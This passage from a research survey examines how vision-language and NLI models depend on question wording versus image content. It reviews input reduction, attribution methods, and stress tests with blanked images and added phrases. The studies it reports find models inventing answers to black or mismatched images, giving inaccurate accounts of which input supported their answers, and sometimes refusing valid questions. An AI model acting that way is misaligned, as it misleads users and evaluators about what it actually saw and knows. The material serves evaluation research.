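The low scores for five features may partly reflect debatable labels. In the neutral examples, the premise names a person without giving a gender, such as Alex, a constable, and the hypothesis refers to "He". Sun and colleagues label these neutral because Alex could be a woman. But a reader could reasonably choose entailment by assuming that "He" means Alex, much as SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. This ambiguity doesn't explain the models' many errors on contradictions.

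Input reduction creates the kind of length difference that pushed GPT-5.1 towards predicting entailment. If a similar model kept predicting entailment for a one-word hypothesis, the prediction might reflect the fact that the shorter claim still follows from the premise, or it might only reflect the length. Word frequency creates a similar ambiguity. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models use word frequency as a clue to entailment, and that fine-tuning increases their reliance on it. The clue often works because many entailments replace a specific word with a more general one, and general words tend to be more common. It fails when a hypothesis uses more common words than the premise but doesn't follow from it.

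## In visual question answering, which words matter, and does the image?

When input reduction shortens "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", the model still answers "yellow" and its confidence barely changes. The fixed context is a photograph, which is present in every run, so reducing the question can't reveal where the answer comes from. There are at least three possibilities, and each calls for a different check:

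| Possible source of "yellow" | How to check |
|---|---|
| The photograph shows little except a yellow flower, so almost any question gets this answer | Give the model the photograph without a question |
| "flower" suggests a question about color, and the model gets the color from the photograph | Keep "flower?" but use a photograph of a red flower |
| "yellow" is a common answer to training questions about flowers | Keep "flower?" but remove the photograph |

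Researchers have run versions of all three checks, mostly with full questions in place of "flower?".

### Cutting the question short

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) gave three neural networks the first words of each question, then added more words in order. The simplest network compressed the whole image into one list of numbers. The other two used attention to give some regions of the image more weight, and one of them had won that year's VQA Challenge.

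| | No attention | Attention | Challenge winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full questions | 54% | 57% | 60% |
| Final answer already reached after half the question | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Share of accuracy kept with half the question | 68% | 74% | 67% |
| Questions with one answer for at least half of their images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

The first half of an English question usually contains the question word, which probably explains much of this. When Agrawal and colleagues removed one part of speech at a time, answers changed most often without words like "what" and "how" and least often without pronouns. On yes-or-no questions, the attention network was as accurate with only the first few words as with the whole question.

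The last row comes from 263 questions, each asked about at least 25 different images. Giving the same answer for many images was often correct, even though it looks like a failure to use them. People wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they asked "What covers the ground?" only when something noticeable, such as snow, covered it. Repeating the usual answer fails on unusual images. One test question asked for the color of some safety cones, which were green. The most similar training questions had the answer "orange", and the simplest network got it wrong.

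Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to examine the Kazemi and Elqursh network, the same design to which Feng and colleagues applied input reduction. For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very", and only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. It also answered "very" to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

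They then listed the words that most often got the top score and deleted all other words from every question. With "color" as the only word on the list, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most questions don't contain "color" and so became empty. The network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when every question was empty, so the word "color" accounts for only the difference.

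In absolute terms, 44.3% of the original accuracy is about 27%, close to the 24% that Agrawal and colleagues' simplest network reached without a question. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from such results that their network relies largely on the image. Agrawal and colleagues instead conclude that their networks rely mainly on the question, because adding the question to the image changed about 40% more answers than adding the image to the question.

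Neither paper reports accuracy with both inputs missing, which would help settle this. If "yes" is right for half of the 38% of questions with a yes-or-no answer, a network that always output "yes" would score about 19% without using either input. Much of the 24% to 27% could therefore come from default answers that don't depend on the words or the picture.

### Too little sensitivity to words, and too much

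To test whether the network ignored words with low scores, Mudrakarta and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each. The ten replacements were nouns that consistently got low scores, including "childhood", "copyrights" and "tweet". "What color is the flower?" might become "What color is the childhood?" The answer stayed the same 75.6% of the time. The figure might be lower for ordinary nouns, since the researchers chose nouns that the network tended to ignore.

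They also put phrases that add no information in front of each question. They built three of the phrases from generic words with high scores and three from words with low scores.

| Phrase added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% |
| in not many words | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% |
| Correct with all three phrases above | 19.0% |
| answer this for me | 49.8% |
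| tell me | 51.3% |
| answer this | 55.7% |
| Correct with all three low-scoring phrases | 46.9% |

The network was therefore not sensitive enough to the subject of a question and too sensitive to words that should make no difference. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that generic words determine the type of answer, and that the network then picks an answer of that type that suits the image. This would explain both results. Replacing "flower" with "childhood" leaves "what color" intact, so the type stays the same. Adding "in not many words" puts "many" into a question that may not be about counting.

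A heatmap of the question that gives "flower" a low score can look wrong and still be faithful, because replacing the word will rarely change the answer. The damage done by a prefix is harder to predict from a heatmap, which scores only the words already in the question. High scores for generic words are a warning, and Mudrakarta and colleagues used them to choose their phrases. But nobody could tell from low scores that adding "tell me" would lower accuracy by almost ten points. Input reduction has the same limitation, because it can find unnecessary words in a question but doesn't test the effect of adding irrelevant ones.

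Newer models also have trouble with added words. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) tested three vision-language models, language models that accept images as well as text. Adding details that didn't change the correct answer usually made the models less accurate.

In reading comprehension, Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to predict when a distracting sentence added to a SQuAD passage would fool a model. Over 1,000 attempts, the added sentence failed to fool the model 63% of the time if it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time if it contained one.

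### Taking the image away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images or videos, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of this accuracy comes from guessing correctly by chance. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 75% with the scans would still get about 50% by guessing, which is two-thirds of its original score.

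Another of their results can't be due to luck. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and options.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. Benchmark designers often use the first method to find questions that don't need an image, so they may be missing some.

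Asadi and colleagues instead discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on a set of college-level questions, but from 61.5% to 15.4% on questions about microscope images. With up to five options per question, random guessing would get at least 20%. A model that tends to repeat the answer it gave without the image could score lower than that, because the filter kept only questions for which that answer was wrong. The shortfall could also be due to chance, since only 240 microscopy questions remained.

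A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it had one. The question and the image could each be enough for the answer, as "color" and "flower" were in the example of two redundant words. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats matching answers only as a proxy for ignoring the image.

### Three measures and four outcomes

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, examined changes in models' probabilities as well as their answers. They gave nine open-weight models 1,000 questions each, once with the real image and once with a black one, making 9,000 model-question pairs. They applied three measures in order.

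1. Latent anomaly detection measures whether the black image registers at all. Hong and Quan took statements such as "The image is completely black" and calculated how much their average log-probability per token rose when the black image replaced the real one. The largest rise had to exceed 1.5, which means that each token became about 4.5 times as probable.

2. The visual necessity score measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the probability of each token with the real image and Q its probability with the black one. Suppose a model gives "yellow" 0.9 and "red" 0.1 with the photograph, and 0.5 each without it. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Hong and Quan averaged the 30% of positions in the response with the highest values and required a result above 1.0.

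3. The last measure is the response to the black image. Another language model judged whether it committed to an answer or refused. A further number, the competition score, records how much more probable the response was than a standard refusal, but it doesn't affect the classification.

| Outcome | Black image registers | Probabilities change enough | Response to black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
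| Perceptual blindness | No | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

These figures correct earlier versions of the paper, which put visual sycophancy at 75.9% and refusal at zero because they used the competition score to decide between the two. A response that a model has just generated is almost always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the response is a refusal. "Sycophancy" is a confusing name, since nobody pressured the models to answer.

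The boundary between a language shortcut and visual sycophancy is fairly arbitrary. Moving the cutoff for the visual necessity score from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. Two people also compared the responses to the real and black images for 150 pairs. In about half of those labeled language shortcuts, the answer had changed or disappeared, so saying that the image made no difference there is too strong. The boundary between answering and refusing is more reliable because it depends on what the model wrote.

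Models with similar accuracy differed enormously:

| Model | Accuracy with image | Blindness | Shortcut | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |

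Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen2.5 model took fewer shortcuts than the smaller one but made up more answers after the black image had registered. In the Llama 3.2 family, refusals fell from 44.5% at 11 billion parameters to 16.9% at 90 billion. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in post-training made the Qwen3 models refuse so often, but they couldn't test this.

A black image is also a fairly easy test of whether a model will refuse to answer. When Hong and Quan replaced it with an unrelated photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B's output described objects implied by the question as present in 14.3% of cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a similar pattern after training models not to answer when the image is blank or wrong. The rate of unsupported answers fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The remaining unsupported answers involved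 wrong images of the same general kind as the right one, and none involved blank images. The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

### Why some questions need the image more than others

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from existing benchmarks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each. For the hardest set, Gemini received only the image, so the wording couldn't come from an existing question. Accuracy fell for all eleven models tested. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on the hardest set, and Phi-4 Multimodal dropped from 49.8% to 10.0%.

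Singla and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of reliance on textual clues, but their own test without images suggests another reason for the drop in scores. Six open-weight models scored only 1% to 9% without images. On the original questions, they scored 5% to 9% without images and 40% to 69% with them. Textual clues were rarely enough on their own, so losing them probably doesn't explain most of the drop, although wording may still help a model that also has the image. The new questions seem to be harder in other ways. Reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers in the hardest set.

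In surgery, the words can be nearly enough. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, wrote two versions of questions about frames from videos of gallbladder operations. The original version names the instrument, as in "What action is the bipolar performing?" The reworded version replaces the name with a description, such as the tool in the operator's right hand, or points to the instrument with a box or an arrow. These are the scores for a LLaVA-OneVision model fine-tuned on the original questions:

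| Question about | Original question, image | Original question, no image | Reworded question, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instrument's action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| The tissue it acts on | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

Surgeons use each instrument for a limited range of actions, so its name narrows down the answer considerably. The model apparently learned these associations and couldn't use the image in their place. Part of the fall to 29.7 may instead come from the out-of-distribution problem, since the model had never trained on the reworded questions. The image mattered more for questions about where one anatomical structure was relative to another. For these, the model scored 20.3 on the reworded questions with the image, but only 11.1 on the original questions without it.

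A model needs the image less when the question's wording narrows down the answer, as the name of an instrument does. The answer format also matters, because a model can guess between "yes" and "no" or rule out an implausible option, but has little chance of guessing the number on a chart. Across the models in *HumanVQA* (2026), which supplies answer options, accuracy was 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it. The weakest models may have gained very little from the image. Refusals also affect the comparison, since a model that declines to answer without an image gets no credit where another might guess correctly.

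Models also differ in how much their answers to the same questions depend on the image. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared the probability of an answer when the model saw the original image with the probability when it saw a completely blurred one. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability fell by less than 30% on a quarter of the questions in one dataset. For Cambrian, it fell by more than 70% on about 90% of the questions across datasets.

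While writing questions, benchmark designers can check whether each one requires both the image and the question text. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, did this for a benchmark on Polish culture and language. They rewrote or dropped questions that models could answer without the image. They also gave models the image and answer options without the question, and reviewed items that the models still got right more than about 60% of the time. An answer that stays the same after input reduction is more informative on questions like these, because the image and options alone are less likely to reveal it.

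### Removing only part of the image

A model can also keep its answer when most of the image is removed. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of tokens, much like the tokens of a text. Randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens reduced the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%, while removing the whole image left all the models near chance. The models needed the image, but a small part of it was usually enough. One reason may be that the image encoder had already mixed information from different regions, so each remaining token could describe more than its own patch.

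Lan and colleagues then edited photographs that contained the object in question. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present in 99% of the originals, in 94% after they blacked out its pixels, and in 84% after they covered it with a black box. A blacked-out object still has a recognizable outline, so some of those answers are reasonable. The models had less reason to answer "yes" when the object was replaced with an unrelated one, but six models still did so between 27% and 63% of the time, presumably because the rest of the scene suggested the original object. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports a similar problem with 452 photographs edited to remove one essential part of an object. Nine models detected the missing part in only 40% to 70% of them.

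The models' preference for "yes" over "no" often weakened after these edits even when the answer stayed the same. Input reduction hides this kind of change too.

### Scoring words and image regions together

Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the image in their baseline, so they scored only the question. Scoring the image too requires a baseline for it. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses integrated gradients with padding in place of the user's text and a black image in place of the real one. It then adds up the absolute scores of the text tokens and the image tokens separately to get a share for each. Those shares depend on the baselines, and absolute scores, unlike signed ones, don't add up to the change in the model's output. The study also approximated the path in 8 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues considered enough.

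Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing methods rarely rank image patches near the top. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of the methods had no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while option letters and punctuation scored highly. These rankings may be wrong, or the model may have relied mostly on text, so the rankings have to be tested by removing tokens.

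Their own method, VTRACE, has three stages. It first estimates from the attention layers how much each token contributes directly to each later token, after subtracting the average contribution of all image tokens or all text tokens. It then adds the indirect contributions that pass through other tokens, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer. If W is a table of the direct contributions and γ sets the weight of each additional step, the total is

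R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because tokens can influence only later tokens. In one example, the relevant evidence was a police officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st when the method followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when it added up all the paths.

The last stage decides how much of the total belongs to the image. Let D_I be the fall in the response's log-probability when padding replaces the image, D_T the fall when it replaces the text, and D_IT the fall when it replaces both. The image's share comes from its Shapley value:

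φ_I = ½(D_I + D_IT − D_T)

The formula for the text's value, φ_T, is the same but with D_I and D_T swapped. If the three falls are 2, 5 and 6, the image's value is 1.5 and the text's is 4.5, so the image's share is 25%.

These shares can't distinguish redundancy from joint dependence. If either input is enough, the falls might be 0, 0 and 6, and each input's share is 3. If both are needed, the falls might be 6, 6 and 6, and each input's share is again 3. LIME had the same problem with the two toy models. D_I shows more directly whether the image was necessary.

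On six benchmarks, VTRACE's joint rankings of words and image patches outperformed those of seven other methods when tokens were deleted or restored in order of importance. Most of the improvement came from adding up the paths. Without that step, the insertion score (higher is better) fell from 0.610 to 0.470, whereas without the balancing of image and text it fell only to 0.602. Both the balancing step and the evaluation use masked inputs, so even that small benefit may partly reflect the choice of test.

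Other researchers use similar tests on heatmaps that cover only the image. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes the highest-ranked patches and measures how far a word's probability falls. *Saliency-R1* (2026) also adds patches back to a blank canvas, and rescales its results using the scores for the blank and original images, much as normalized sufficiency does for text.

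### Models' own statements about a missing input

One could also ask the model whether it needs the missing image. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested how ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answer this kind of question. They gave each model one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked it to name the film's genres, predict its answer if it also had the poster, and state whether the summary was sufficient. They then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction.

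The tasks included the film genres, two kinds of math problem in which the text and the image contain the same information, and driving questions with half of the camera views withheld. The table shows the median across models and choices of missing input.

| Task | Predicted a different answer | Answer actually changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Math, parity of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
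| Math, maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The gap on film genres is partly due to strict scoring, which counted adding or dropping a single genre as a change. A looser rule lowered the rate of changed answers from 70.1% to 62.9%. The prompt also told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two models raised the predicted rate on this task from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate.

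A more basic reason to be careful with these predictions is that a low rate of predicted changes is compatible with an accurate sense of uncertainty. Someone who has read only a plot summary may expect the poster to matter without knowing how it will change the answer, so their best single guess at the later answer could still be their current one.

The statements about sufficiency are a fairer test, because a model can label its information insufficient without predicting a new answer. When models did this for film genres, restoring the missing input changed the answer 77.6% of the time. But they rarely did it, and had labeled the information insufficient for only 13.9% of the answers that changed, compared with 58.6% on the driving questions.

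Models also overestimated how often a single input was enough when they explained an answer after receiving both inputs. On film genres, they described only the text as enough for their answer in 48.8% of cases, but this was true in 25.5%. They described neither input as enough alone in 14.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% when Javadov and colleagues ran the models on each input separately.

The driving questions gave a more favorable result. Annotators had marked which camera view supported each answer, so the models' explanations could be checked against those labels. When a model named one set of views as the source of its answer, it named the right set 97.3% of the time. Testing which set reproduced the answer on its own identified the right one 86.9% of the time, counting only cases where exactly one set reproduced it. A model's statement may therefore correctly locate the evidence in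 the input while poorly predicting how the model will behave without that evidence. However, there were only 55 of these questions, and asking for the explanation sometimes changed the answer.
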